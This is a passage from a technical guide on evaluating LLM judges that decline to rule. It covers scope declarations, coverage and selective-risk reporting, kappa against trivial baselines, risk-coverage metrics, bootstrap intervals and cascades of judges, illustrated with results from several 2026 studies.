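7. The sample size, counted in returned verdicts and large enough to allow for some errors.
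8. What the team will do if the judge fails.

A product name doesn't identify a judge, because a provider can change the model behind it. Vaccaro therefore asks for the full version identifier and the date of access. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a program compared the model identifier returned by each call with the declared one and stopped the run if they differed.

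A declaration can also set the penalty for departing from it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes four preregistered studies around a longevity-tuned language model. The fourth study's rules made every claim "descriptive only" if any deviation was recorded. A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdict on that study's claims.

A team can try many rules and then declare the one that worked. Vaccaro asks teams to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether the results influenced the plan. A dishonest team can lie about this, but a final test on data that nobody has seen still protects the estimate, because the team can't have tuned its rule to chance patterns in that data.

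### A thirteen-part declaration

A more detailed form is the projectibility declaration, which Reynolds proposed in July 2026. A projection extends a result from observed cases to unobserved ones, and projectibility is whether the evidence supports that extension. The declaration has thirteen fields, which are filled in below for the imaginary judge of factual answers.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
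| Source observations | Verdicts and reference labels for 400 test answers |
| Target | English answers of 150 words or fewer, with a known answer on file |
| Object | The judge's version and prompt, the scope script and the threshold |
| Unit and population | One answer per question, drawn at random from the log |
| Conditions | Temperature, retries and what the judge can see |
| Outcome and loss | The verdict differs from the label; all errors count equally |
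| Period | Test answers from October; use from December to May |
| Defeaters (differences that could overturn the claim) | A new system writes the answers; questions become harder |
| Evidence design | A separate test sample from the newest system |
| Decision rule | Supported if the upper bound on selective risk is below 10%, defeated if the lower bound is above 10%, otherwise unresolved |
| Interface (relation to other evidence) | Replaces the judge's benchmark score as evidence for this use |
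| Transmission (what to preserve when combining results) | Separate error rates for each system that wrote answers |
| Update trigger | A change to the judge, the prompt or the list of systems |

Reynolds wrote the form for AI evaluation in general, and it has no field for coverage, so a team with a selective judge should add one.

Reynolds illustrates the decision rule with invented results for an Ontario law firm that uses AI to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm tolerates defects in 3% of final memos. It counts a use as supported if the upper 95% bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no memo contains a citation that can't be traced. For memos on termination clauses, one defect in 200 gives an upper bound of 2.35%, so the use is supported. With irrelevant cases added to the search results, two defects give an upper bound of 3.11%, which leaves that condition unresolved.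 For memos on reasonable notice, 18 defects give a lower bound of 5.90%, so the use is defeated.

The example also shows why a team needs to calculate the sample size in advance. With 200 memos, the rule allows one defect, so a process with a true defect rate of 1% would meet the bound only about 40% of the time. With 400 memos, the rule would allow six defects, and the same process would meet the bound about 89% of the time. Without this calculation, the team may run an expensive test that is likely to end as "unresolved" even if the judge is good.

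If a firm's claim fails its test, the firm may fall back on a narrower policy that it wrote down beforehand, but it may not redefine the target around the requests that happened to pass. Reynolds concedes that an evaluator can still rescue a failed claim by narrowing it. This is especially tempting with selective judges, because the method works by narrowing the scope. A team that drops the worst group after the final test has used its test set to choose the scope, so it needs new items to test the narrower rule.

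### Predicting A/B tests

In an A/B test, a website randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and records which version leads to more purchases or sign-ups. Squoosh, a company that sells evaluations of web pages, tested whether a judge could predict the winner from screenshots. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports six weeks of these preregistered experiments. Squoosh is reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't obtain the underlying A/B tests, which came from an agency that asked to remain anonymous.

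The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the order of the two screenshots balanced across votes. The new version had won 76% of the collection's decisive tests, so always choosing it would look accurate. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 330 tests, κ was 0.141 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.248), so the judge did slightly better than chance.

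Dooskin recalculated the statistics behind the reference labels and found that 148 of the 336 recorded winners came from tests without statistically significant results. On the significant tests alone, κ was 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264.

Dooskin then looked for a gate, a rule that returns only the judge's more confident verdicts. With c votes for the old version and v for the new one, the margin is |c − v| / (c + v). A margin of 0.6 means the votes split 80 to 20.

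| Gate | Coverage | κ, all labels | κ, significant labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.141 | 0.108 |
| Margin of 0.6 or more | 49% | 0.294 | 0.311 |
| Margin of 0.8 or more | 38% | 0.301 | 0.267 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.268 | 0.165 |

The second row is the paper's main positive result. Its κ of 0.311 (interval 0.025 to 0.555) is the only figure in the last column whose interval excludes zero. But Dooskin chose that gate after seeing the results and labels the finding exploratory. By a rough calculation, a simple correction for comparing four options would widen the interval enough to include zero.

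The preregistered test used the stricter unanimity gate, which had given a κ of 0.349 on development data. It was run on 109 tests that had not been used to calibrate the gate, although an earlier configuration of the judge had scored about 103 of them once. The preregistration allowed no search over thresholds. It also ruled out a "confirmed" verdict, because Dooskin expected about 33 unanimous calls and had calculated that confirmation needed about 140.

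The judge made 33 calls, for a coverage of 30.3%, within the predicted range of 25% to 35%. But κ was −0.100, with an interval from −0.200 to 0.000, which the declared rule classed as "inconclusive". This is fair, because the old version had won only two of the 33 tests, and the judge missed both. Two cases give little evidence of whether a judge can recognise such a win. A declaration for data this lopsided should set a minimum for each outcome as well as for the total number of calls.

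The judge was also consistent. An earlier run had made unanimous calls on 31 of the same tests, and the two runs agreed on all 31. A team that measured only this reliability would have thought the judge excellent, but its calls were not valid, because they didn't match what visitors did.

Dooskin's explanation is that the judge learned the industry's folk wisdom about web design and applies it in every vote. Judges built with a different model or prompt agreed with each other at a κ of 0.74 to 0.88, but with real outcomes at only about 0.2. Sixteen votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, much as Kohli found for panels of different models. On 50 tests, fifteen experienced practitioners also agreed with each other (κ = 0.53) far more than with the outcomes (κ = −0.03).

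The margin gate of 0.6 still has no test on fresh data, and the one gate that was tested that way showed no skill. The paper's title overstates these results. To its credit, Squoosh published the failed result and keeps the gate off by default until a larger test succeeds. In June 2026 it registered a pilot on about 300 tests from another company. If the pilot uses unanimity, 30% coverage would give about 90 calls, still short of 140.

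### Seventeen judges and a withdrawn certificate

A scope can also describe which comparisons stay the same when the evaluator changes a reasonable choice. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, call such choices the evaluation contract. They include the version of the reference labels, the scoring formula and the threshold. The method, published in November 2026, has five steps:

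1. Declare. List the choices and freeze the results under each one.
2. Measure. Count how often changing a choice reverses the order of two systems.
3. Scope. Keep the groups that are large enough, and have few enough reversals, for a useful exact binomial bound.
4. Certify. Publish the bound for those groups.
5. Hedge. Report everything else as tied or dependent on the contract.

One application concerned the choice of judge. Seventeen language models had judged the same 49,938 pairs of chatbot responses. Lu and colleagues declared beforehand that a comparison would need hedging if no more than 60% of the judges agreed on the winner. After they removed 271 pairs that every judge called a tie, 12.25% of the remaining pairs met this condition, with an upper bound of 12.4%.

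That bound describes these seventeen judges. When Lu and colleagues resampled the panel, the share ranged from 6.2% to 22.9%. When they used one half of the panel to predict disagreement on the other half, a bound that should have held in 90% of trials held in only 55%, because the judges' verdicts were correlated.

Most judges agree on the other 88% of comparisons, but their verdicts can still be wrong. The judges' average accuracy was 64% on pairs with a clear human preference. Human labels were also clear on 3,969 of the 6,083 contested comparisons, so about two-thirds of the disagreement came from judge error rather than close calls. The census can identify comparisons to send to a person, but a team that needs accurate verdicts still has to check the uncontested ones against reference labels.

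Lu and colleagues also applied the method to systems that extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents, but there they withdrew a certificate meant to limit how often a procedure ranked two systems in the wrong order. They set a confidence threshold on one version of the reference labels and tested it on another. In one direction, twelve wrong orderings had the maximum confidence of 1.00, so no threshold could exclude them. In the other direction, 42.9% of the returned orderings were wrong, against a target of 20%.

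For a related procedure, they first set a target of 10%. It failed, and they raised the target to 20%, which a revised version met. They disclose that they changed the target after seeing the failure. The revised version's calibration set had 13 pairs, and a 10% target needs at least 22, so they could have ruled out the original target by simple arithmetic before the run.

Another rule failed because of its wording. Lu and colleagues had said beforehand that they would give up a headline claim if any fixed method declared significantly fewer false ties than theirs. A method that never declares a tie has no false ties, so the condition was met (p = 0.016). They kept the claim, saying they had meant only methods that sometimes declare ties. That is probably what they meant, but they added the restriction after seeing the result. Trying a failure rule on a few trivial methods, such as "always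 answer" and "never answer", would catch this kind of mistake.

They also kept their declarations in their own repository, without an independent timestamp. A public registry would give readers better evidence that the rules were fixed before the tests.

### Is preregistration too slow?

Writing a scope declaration need not take long, which matters because new judges appear every few weeks and a team may want to switch models before it has finished testing. Squoosh registered its first benchmark on May 24, 2026, had a result on May 26, and had run more than a dozen further experiments by June 10. Collecting reference labels usually takes much longer, with or without a declaration.

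Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, take advantage of how often new models are released. A researcher develops a procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible future models, and runs it on the first of these to come out. The researcher can't tune the procedure on that model because it doesn't exist yet at registration. For the models they considered, a researcher starting on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days (median 10.3) for the next release.

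One test of the idea used two questions where the true effect was zero, including whether the second of two ordinary days of eating had fewer calories. It covered 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and checked whether a combination that produced a false effect on one model also did so on the next. The effect failed to carry over in 73.9% of cases on one question and 72.7% on the other. On the calorie question, a combination that had produced a false effect on one model did so on the next 27% of the time, barely more than the rate of about 24% among all valid combinations.

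The evidence comes from two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each. The approach also fits a selective judge less well than it fits an ordinary experiment, because a scope rule describes the weaknesses of a particular judge. If a rule chosen for one judge fails on its successor, the rule may have worked by chance, or the new judge may have different weaknesses. The test is still useful to a team that already plans to switch to the new judge.

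Reynolds says a new model doesn't require starting again. The scope rule, reference labels and scoring procedure can often stay, and only claims about the judge's outputs need new evidence. Whether the old scope remains valid in the meantime is a separate question. Reynolds also accepts a lighter process for narrower uses, such as a small audit of past cases followed by a trial that runs the system alongside normal work without affecting it.

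The same labels can be reused only so many times. If a team runs twenty judges on the same final test and keeps the best, it has the same problem as with the twenty groups, but with judges instead of subjects. Rotating the held-out data, as Reynolds suggests, helps. A team can label more items than it first needs and keep some unused for each later judge.

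## What should be reported instead of a single accuracy figure?

At the end of the final test, every input has a reference label and either a verdict or no verdict. If the judge has two possible verdicts, six counts contain most of what a reader needs. The table gives them for the thousand answers used earlier, after the judge has abstained on 300 long proofs and on 100 short answers where its confidence was low. (The split between correct and incorrect answers is new, and invented like the rest of the example.)

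| Reference label | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" | No verdict | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 443 | 7 | 190 | 640 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 138 | 210 | 360 |

A minimum report needs nine lines, and most of them follow from these counts.

| Line | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 60% (600 verdicts) |
| Selective risk, with an interval | 3.2% (19 of 600); upper bound 4.3% at δ = 0.10 |
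| Generalised risk | 1.9% (19 of 1,000) |
| Full-coverage accuracy | 80.1% |
| Coverage by class | 70% of correct answers, 42% of incorrect ones |
| Coverage by stratum | 86% of short answers, 0% of long proofs |
| Reasons for no verdict | 300 out of scope, 100 below the threshold, 0 output failures |
| Trivial baseline on the same 600 | 75%, from always answering "correct" |

The reported number of inputs has to include the ones the judge declined. If a judge gives verdicts on 600 of 1,000 answers and the team reports only those 600, readers can't tell that the judge declined the other 400.

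Selective risk is useful for deciding how far to trust a single verdict. Someone who runs the judge on a whole stream of work needs generalised risk, which gives the number of wrong verdicts to expect per thousand answers submitted. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. As shown earlier, a stricter threshold can raise selective risk, but generalised risk falls or stays the same, because the number of inputs doesn't change and the judge makes no new wrong verdicts. Generalised risk should also be reported with coverage, because a judge that never rules has a generalised risk of zero.

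Full-coverage accuracy separates the judge's quality from the effect of abstaining. Here abstaining raised accuracy from 80.1% to 96.8%. Many teams would still prefer a judge that was right on 95% of all thousand answers, but selective accuracy alone would not show its advantage. To measure full-coverage accuracy, a team runs the judge on every test input and applies the scope rule and threshold afterwards.

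### Which cases have no verdict?

In the example, the judge caught 92% of the incorrect answers it ruled on. But it ruled on only 42% of all the incorrect answers, so it caught 138 of 360, or 38%. Anyone using the judge to find bad answers needs the 38% figure.

A comparison from September 2026 shows how large this difference can get. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested how well JEV and four generative judges could decide whether an AI agent had behaved unsafely, using 5,219 traces, which are records of what an agent did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest accuracy, averaging 92.1% over four collections of traces, and the lowest coverage, 58.8%. Its results on one collection, ATBench500, were as follows.

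| Reference label | Verdict "unsafe" | Verdict "safe" | No valid verdict | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 14 | 2 | 234 | 250 |
| Safe | 0 | 135 | 115 | 250 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 149 of the 151 traces it covered, an accuracy of 98.7%. Its F1 score for unsafe traces was 93.3%, almost the same as JEV's 93.8%. But it caught only 14 of the 250 unsafe traces, while JEV caught 241.

Metrics calculated on the covered subset can't show how many unsafe traces were excluded from it. Overall coverage of 30.2% shows that most traces were excluded, but not that unsafe traces were excluded more often than safe ones. The judge covered 54.0% of the safe traces but only 6.4% of the unsafe ones, and it caught 14 unsafe traces. If it had covered 30.2% of each class with the same accuracy, it would have caught about 66.

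The report should also break coverage down by type of input, such as language, subject or system being judged, to show whose work the judge leaves unmarked. Where a stratum has enough verdicts to estimate selective risk, the report should include that too.

### Abstentions and failures

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's missing verdicts were probably not abstentions. Wang and Gao treat them as missing or invalid outputs, and the prompt required the judge to return a risk score from 1 to 5, with no option to decline. A trace with conflicting evidence was supposed to get a 3, which counted as "unsafe". The paper doesn't break the missing outputs down by cause, so they could include timeouts, refusals or badly formatted answers.

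The failures lowered coverage of unsafe traces more than coverage of safe ones for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Next in all four collections. This may be because the prompt asked for quoted evidence with an unsafe verdict, which makes the output longer and more likely to break the required format. If so, a team could fix the problem by repairing the format, but changing a confidence threshold wouldn't help.

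A report should therefore count at least these reasons separately:

- the input was outside the declared scope, and which clause excluded it;
- the confidence score was below the threshold;
- the judge returned "cannot decide";
- the judge returned nothing usable, because of a timeout, a refusal or a formatting error.

All four leave the user without a verdict, so all four reduce coverage. But only the first three are decisions not to rule, and a team shouldn't describe a crash as caution. The report also needs the retry rule, because retries can turn failures into verdicts. (An input with no reference label is a separate problem. The judge may have ruled on it, but nobody can mark the verdict.)

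*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) uses a more detailed set of labels. Its evaluator is a program, not a learned judge, and it checks whether an optimisation model written by an AI matches a reference model, in seven different senses. When the program can't decide, it records whether the method reached no conclusion, ran out of time, met a structure it doesn't support, or faced a question that didn't apply. A fifth label marks cases where an earlier step failed and the program never reached the question. Seventeen errors by a model provider received this label and did not count against the model's quality.

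Their results also show why a coverage figure should be reported with its denominator. After loading a model, the program had to match the model's variables to the reference. It did so for 82.9% of the loaded models from GPT-5.4, 83.3% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83.7% from Qwen3.5. As shares of all 346 tasks, the figures are 80.1%, 37.6% and 47.4%, because far fewer of the models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 had loaded.

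"Coverage" can mean different things even within one study. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four ways of running an AI code reviewer. For three of them, coverage was the share of the reviewer's claims that a verification step had settled (between 66% and 69%). For the fourth, which had no verification step, it was the share of claims on which the scoring model reached a decision (92.6%). Kwon withdrew a test of the difference (p < 0.001) because the two numbers measured different things.

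The same study had runs in which every reviewing model failed. The software logged these runs as "unreviewed", since an empty list of findings would otherwise look like clean code. An empty result from any judge that searches for problems is ambiguous in the same way, so a report should count it as "no problem found" only if the judge finished.

### A trivial baseline on the covered subset

Abstaining can leave a covered subset whose labels are easy to guess. A rule that always answers "safe" is right half the time on all of ATBench500, but 89.4% of the time on the 151 traces that DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered.

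The fairest comparison is therefore between the judge and a trivial rule on the same covered subset. In the A/B-test study described earlier, the judge made 33 unanimous calls on which version of a web page had won, with a κ of −0.10.

| Actual winner | Called A | Called B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| All | 6 | 27 | 33 |

The judge was right 25 times out of 33 (75.8%), while always answering B would have been right 31 times (93.9%). A team could still advertise the judge as "about 76% accurate when confident".

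Cohen's κ builds this kind of comparison into the score. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would be expected if the judge made the same number of A and B calls but placed them at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o = 25/33 = 0.758. The judge called A on 6 of the 33 tests, and A won 2 of them, so

p_e = (6/33)(2/33) + (27/33)(31/33) = 0.780.

That gives κ = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10. The judge did slightly worse than its own calls would do on average if shuffled. A judge that always answers B gets κ = 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 31/33.

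MCPHunt, a collection of 3,615 agent traces, is a less extreme case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right on 92.9% of the traces it covered, and always answering "safe" would have been right on 92.4%. The κ calculated from Wang and Gao's counts is 0.17.

κ can't replace coverage by class, though. On ATBench500 the same judge has a κ of 0.93, because it did classify the traces it covered very well.

Giving the most common answer every time isn't always the strongest trivial rule. Dooskin also ran baselines that counted the pixels that differed between the two screenshots and baselines that used simple features of the page's code. For a judge that compares two responses, "choose the longer one" is an obvious candidate. The team should name the baseline in its declaration, before the final test.

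### Risk-coverage curves

The lines so far describe one threshold, whereas a risk-coverage curve shows the results at every threshold. To draw one, we sort the test verdicts from most to least confident and accept them one at a time. After each, we plot the selective risk of those accepted so far against coverage.

Suppose a judge returns 20 verdicts, 4 of them wrong, and we can rank the verdicts by either of two confidence scores. Score C ranks one wrong verdict first and the other three last. Score D ranks the wrong verdicts 13th to 16th.

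| | Score C | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Selective risk at 60% coverage | 8.3% | 0% |
| Highest coverage with selective risk of 10% or less | 85% | 65% |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.077 |
| AUGRC | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The third and fourth rows, risk at fixed coverage and coverage at fixed risk, are the usual ways to read a single point off the curve. They favour different scores here because the curves cross. At 60% coverage, Score C lets in one error and Score D lets in none. At 85%, Score C still lets in only one, but Score D lets in all four.

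Both readings here rely on a threshold chosen with the test set's own labels. For a deployed judge, the figure to report comes from a threshold fixed before the test.

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, summarises the whole curve in one number. On a sample, it is the average of the selective risks with one verdict accepted, two accepted, and so on up to all of them. Lower is better, and Score D has by far the lowest AURC.

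### The objection to AURC

Scores C and D have the same accuracy and AUROC but different AURCs. Nearly all of the gap comes from Score C's first verdict, which is wrong. That error makes the selective risk 100% after one verdict, 50% after two and 33% after three, and it raises every later average too. It contributes 0.180 of Score C's AURC of 0.195.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the general weighting. Let G be the share of inputs with a confidence score no higher than this one's. Then AURC is the average loss when each error has the weight

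−ln(1 − G).

The weights that AURC gives to errors average 1. An error at the 10th percentile of confidence has a weight of 0.11, one at the median 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. A confident error can therefore count more than 40 times as much as an unconfident one. The usual estimate of AURC is also biased on small samples, although it approaches the true value as the sample grows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods. Selective risk is the right measure once a threshold is set, because it applies to verdicts that have already been accepted. Averaging it over every possible threshold gives a very large influence to the few verdicts that even the strictest thresholds accept. As a result, AURC can improve when both the classifier's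 accuracy and its ranking get worse.

They found this in practice on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where AURC gave a better score to one system than to another that was more accurate and ranked its errors better. The second system had made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones were enough to reverse the order. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the reference labels, which is a concern for anyone who checks judges against human preferences.

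Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. When every error counts equally, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

With an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.75, this gives

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.20 + ½ × 0.20² = 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06.

AUGRC is the share of all inputs on which the judge returns a wrong verdict, averaged over every level of coverage. For a judge with 80% accuracy, a random confidence score would give 0.10 and a perfect one 0.02. Each error is weighted by its confidence percentile, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about ten times as much as one at the 10th.

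(Another way to read it is to draw one verdict at random and then a second to set the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first is wrong and would be accepted. Traub and colleagues describe it instead as the chance that, of two random verdicts, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher confidence. That chance is 0.12 here, twice the AUGRC.)

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of 13 confidence scores ranked in the top three on five of six datasets, so the choice of metric can determine which method a paper recommends.

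The objection to AURC is sound for general comparisons, but confident errors matter to a user who accepts only the most confident verdicts. Score D is better at 60% coverage, but AUGRC is the same for both scores, so it doesn't help someone choose between them.

AUGRC also mixes accuracy with ranking. A judge with 88% accuracy and a random confidence score has an AUGRC of 0.06 as well. Abstaining would not improve its accuracy on the cases it still decides, but it would help the judge with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 a good deal. Reporting accuracy and AUROC beside the area distinguishes the two judges.

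### When does a curve help?

A curve or its area is useful before anyone has fixed a threshold. A developer who publishes a new confidence score doesn't know what risk its users will accept, so results at many thresholds are more informative than a result at one. But if nobody would run a judge that declines more than half of its cases, the left half of the curve shouldn't affect the choice of score. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area over only the relevant part of the curve.

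Once a team has frozen its threshold, the deployed operating point matters most. High accuracy at 20% coverage doesn't help if the judge runs at 85%. The nine lines describe the deployed operating point, and the curve across coverage levels can go in an appendix for readers who might choose a different one. If a team limits the judge by a declared scope and has no confidence score, there is no curve to draw.

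### Intervals when coverage varies

The exact binomial bound from the threshold section is still valid for selective risk on the final test, provided the items are independent and the gate was fixed before the test. It gives the 4.3% in the example report.

Metrics such as κ have no such simple formula, so people usually estimate their intervals with a bootstrap, which measures how much a result changes when the test set is redrawn from itself. Dooskin used this version for the A/B tests:

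1. Draw as many inputs as the full test set contains, with replacement. Include the declined inputs in the draw.
2. Apply the frozen gate to the resampled set.
3. Calculate the metric on the verdicts that pass.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Resampling only the returned verdicts is a shortcut that holds their number fixed. That number would vary across new test sets of the same size, so Dooskin warns that the resulting interval is too narrow. With a fixed threshold the effect on κ is small, about 1% of the interval's width by a rough calculation for 33 calls out of 109 tests. It matters much more for generalised risk, which changes directly with coverage, and for gates that depend on the sample, such as "accept the most confident half". For these gates, the bootstrap has to recompute the cutoff in each resample.

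Resampling can't supply cases that the test set lacks. None of the 33 calls was a correct call of A, and without one κ can't be positive in any resample. A won only two of the tests, so about 13% of resamples would contain neither, and κ is then exactly zero. This is why the interval's upper limit is exactly zero, so that limit isn't evidence that the judge has no skill.

### Intervals when items come in groups

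Test items often come in groups, such as several answers to one question or repeated runs on one file. If the judge misreads a question, it may misjudge every answer to that question, so 600 verdicts on 200 questions contain less information than 600 verdicts on 600 questions.

In Kwon's code-review study, each reviewer set-up ran three times on each of eight files, looking for a planted defect. One set-up found the defect in 22 of its 24 runs and another in 14. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017 for this difference, assuming that the 24 runs of each set-up are independent.

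Kwon then treated the file as the unit of analysis. With three runs per file, the better set-up led by 3, 1, 1, 1 and 2 runs on five files and tied on the other three. If the set-ups were equally good, each of those five differences would be equally likely to favour either one. All five would favour the same set-up in only two of the 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. For another pair of set-ups, which found 18 and 9 defects, treating the file as the unit raised p from 0.019 to 0.109.

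Neither difference is significant by the usual standard, although the study could easily have reported both as findings. More repeats wouldn't have helped much, because all three runs gave the same result in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up. Kwon calculates that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files to have an 80% chance of detecting moderate effects.

For a judge, the simplest remedy is a bootstrap that resamples questions instead of individual answers, keeps all the answers to each question together, and then applies the gate. With only a few questions, the bootstrap's intervals become unreliable, and the right response is to collect more questions.

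The formula used earlier for correlated judges gives a rough idea of the cost. If each question has m answers and the errors on them have a correlation of ρ, then n verdicts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With three answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the 600 verdicts in the example provide about as much information as 300 independent ones, so the upper bound on selective risk rises from 4.3% to about 4.9%.

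Another option is a statistical model, such as the generalised linear mixed models that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses in AI 800-3. These estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from item difficulty. NIST tested them on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and reports that they measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. Mixed models require more assumptions than a bootstrap, but they also show which items are hard, which helps in choosing a judge's scope.

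### Indeterminate results in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to report tests that can come back positive, negative or indeterminate. STARD 2015, a checklist for published studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks researchers to explain how they handled indeterminate results and, in a separate item, missing data. Indeterminate results correspond to a judge's abstentions, and missing data to its output failures. The checklist does not prescribe a method for handling either.

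The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests warns against discarding indeterminate results, because doing so can bias measured performance. One option it describes is to calculate performance twice, counting the indeterminate cases first as positive and then as negative. Counting DeepSeek-V4-Pro's missing verdicts on ATBench500 in these two ways gives very different results.

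| Treatment of missing verdicts | Unsafe traces flagged | Safe traces cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.5% | 100% |
| Count them as "unsafe" | 99.2% | 54.0% |
| Count them as "safe" | 5.6% | 100% |

The second row describes a system that blocks every trace without a verdict, and the third describes one that lets them all through. The first row leaves out these 349 traces, which a real system has to handle somehow. When the results in the second and third rows differ this much, the judge's usefulness depends mostly on how the system handles the traces without a verdict.

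Official guidance on AI evaluation is not yet this detailed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It recommends checking a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, reporting uncertainty, and keeping the judge's full logs because summary statistics aren't enough by themselves. Its recommendations don't cover judges that abstain. It builds on a draft that NIST released for public comment in January 2026 through *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. That draft has a section on analysing and reporting results.

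The advice on sampling and logs also applies to a judge that abstains, but the sample must represent all the inputs the judge will receive, including those it will decline, and the logs must record the declined cases too. An outside reader can then use the sample and logs to recompute the six counts and check the rest of the report.

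## Who decides the cases that the judge declines?

A team can send a declined case to a stronger judge, give the same judge more evidence, ask several more judges, pass the case to a person, or leave it without a verdict.

| Option | Coverage | Extra cost | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge | Rises | A second call for each declined case | Holds if every judge passes its own test with a share of δ |
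| More evidence | Rises, mostly where the judge lacked facts | A search and a second call | Holds for thresholds fixed in advance; searching for them needs a correction |
| More judges | Rises if their errors differ | One call for each added judge | None until the team calibrates the panel as a whole |
| A person | Reaches 100% | Wages | Does not cover the person's labels |
| No verdict | Stays the same | None | Holds for the covered subset |

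### A stronger judge

A cascade tries judges in order of price, and each one sees only the cases that the earlier ones declined. Jung and colleagues set up and run theirs as follows:

1. List the judges from cheapest to most expensive and give each an equal share of δ.
2. Set the first judge's threshold on the whole calibration set, using fixed-sequence testing.
3. Remove the calibration items that this judge would accept, and set the next judge's threshold on the rest. Repeat for each judge.
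4. Give each new case to the first judge. If its confidence reaches its threshold, return the verdict. Otherwise try the next judge.
5. If the last judge is also unsure, abstain.

The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of its judges' risks on the cases they each settle, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Splitting δ among the judges keeps the total chance of a miss within δ, but each judge then needs more labels. With three judges, δ = 0.10 and a 10% target error rate, a judge with no calibration errors needs 33 accepted items instead of 22, and the later judges have fewer items available.

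(The proof treats the earlier thresholds as fixed, although the same labels help to set all of them. Only the few items just below an earlier threshold can cause trouble, so the effect is probably small. Fresh calibration items for each judge would remove it.)

These are the results on Chatbot Arena for judges from 2023 and 2024, with a target of 80% agreement and one prompt per judge.

| Judges | Agreement | Coverage | Runs on target | Relative cost |
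|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on every pair | 77.8% | 100% | 13.9% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 0.215 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 90.8% | 0.126 |

Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker judge reduced coverage by nine points but left agreement unchanged, because calibration makes weaker judges abstain more often.

The 0.215 figure looks too low. That cascade declined 22.4% of the pairs and should have sent all of them to GPT-4 first, which would cost about 0.224 even before counting the pairs that GPT-4 settled. Runs in which GPT-4 failed calibration, and so judged nothing, might explain the gap. A similar cascade would probably cost closer to a third.

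At a stricter target of 85% agreement, coverage fell to 60.9% and the cost rose to 0.655. Using five simulated annotators per judge instead of one raised coverage to 63.2%, but it also raised the cost to 2.85, nearly three times the cost of calling GPT-4 once on every pair.

### Cascades that never abstain

The last judge can instead rule on everything it receives. Coverage is then 100% and nothing limits the error rate, so the aim is to match the stronger judge for less money. If all cases cost about the same, the cascade's cost relative to the stronger judge alone is

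c₁ / c₂ + s,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two judges' prices per case and s is the share of cases passed on. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling changes in a system from changes in its judge, gives prices of $0.000195 per call for a cheap judge and $0.00156 for a strong one. The first term is then 0.125, so a cascade saves money only if it passes on fewer than 87.5% of cases.

The first term almost vanishes for JEV, which costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues chose a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, froze it, and tested the cascade on 1,610 others. JEV judged each pair in both orders and passed on 31.5% of them, which included 85% of its errors. The cascade was right on 93.4% of pairs and GPT-6 alone on 92.5%, and the cascade cost 41% as much. (The cost is higher than the formula predicts because the pairs passed on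 were more expensive than average.)

The savings depend on the task. The cascade cost 27% as much as GPT-6 on RewardBench and 67% as much on JudgeBench. In a live test on two new workloads, where JEV trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's fee.

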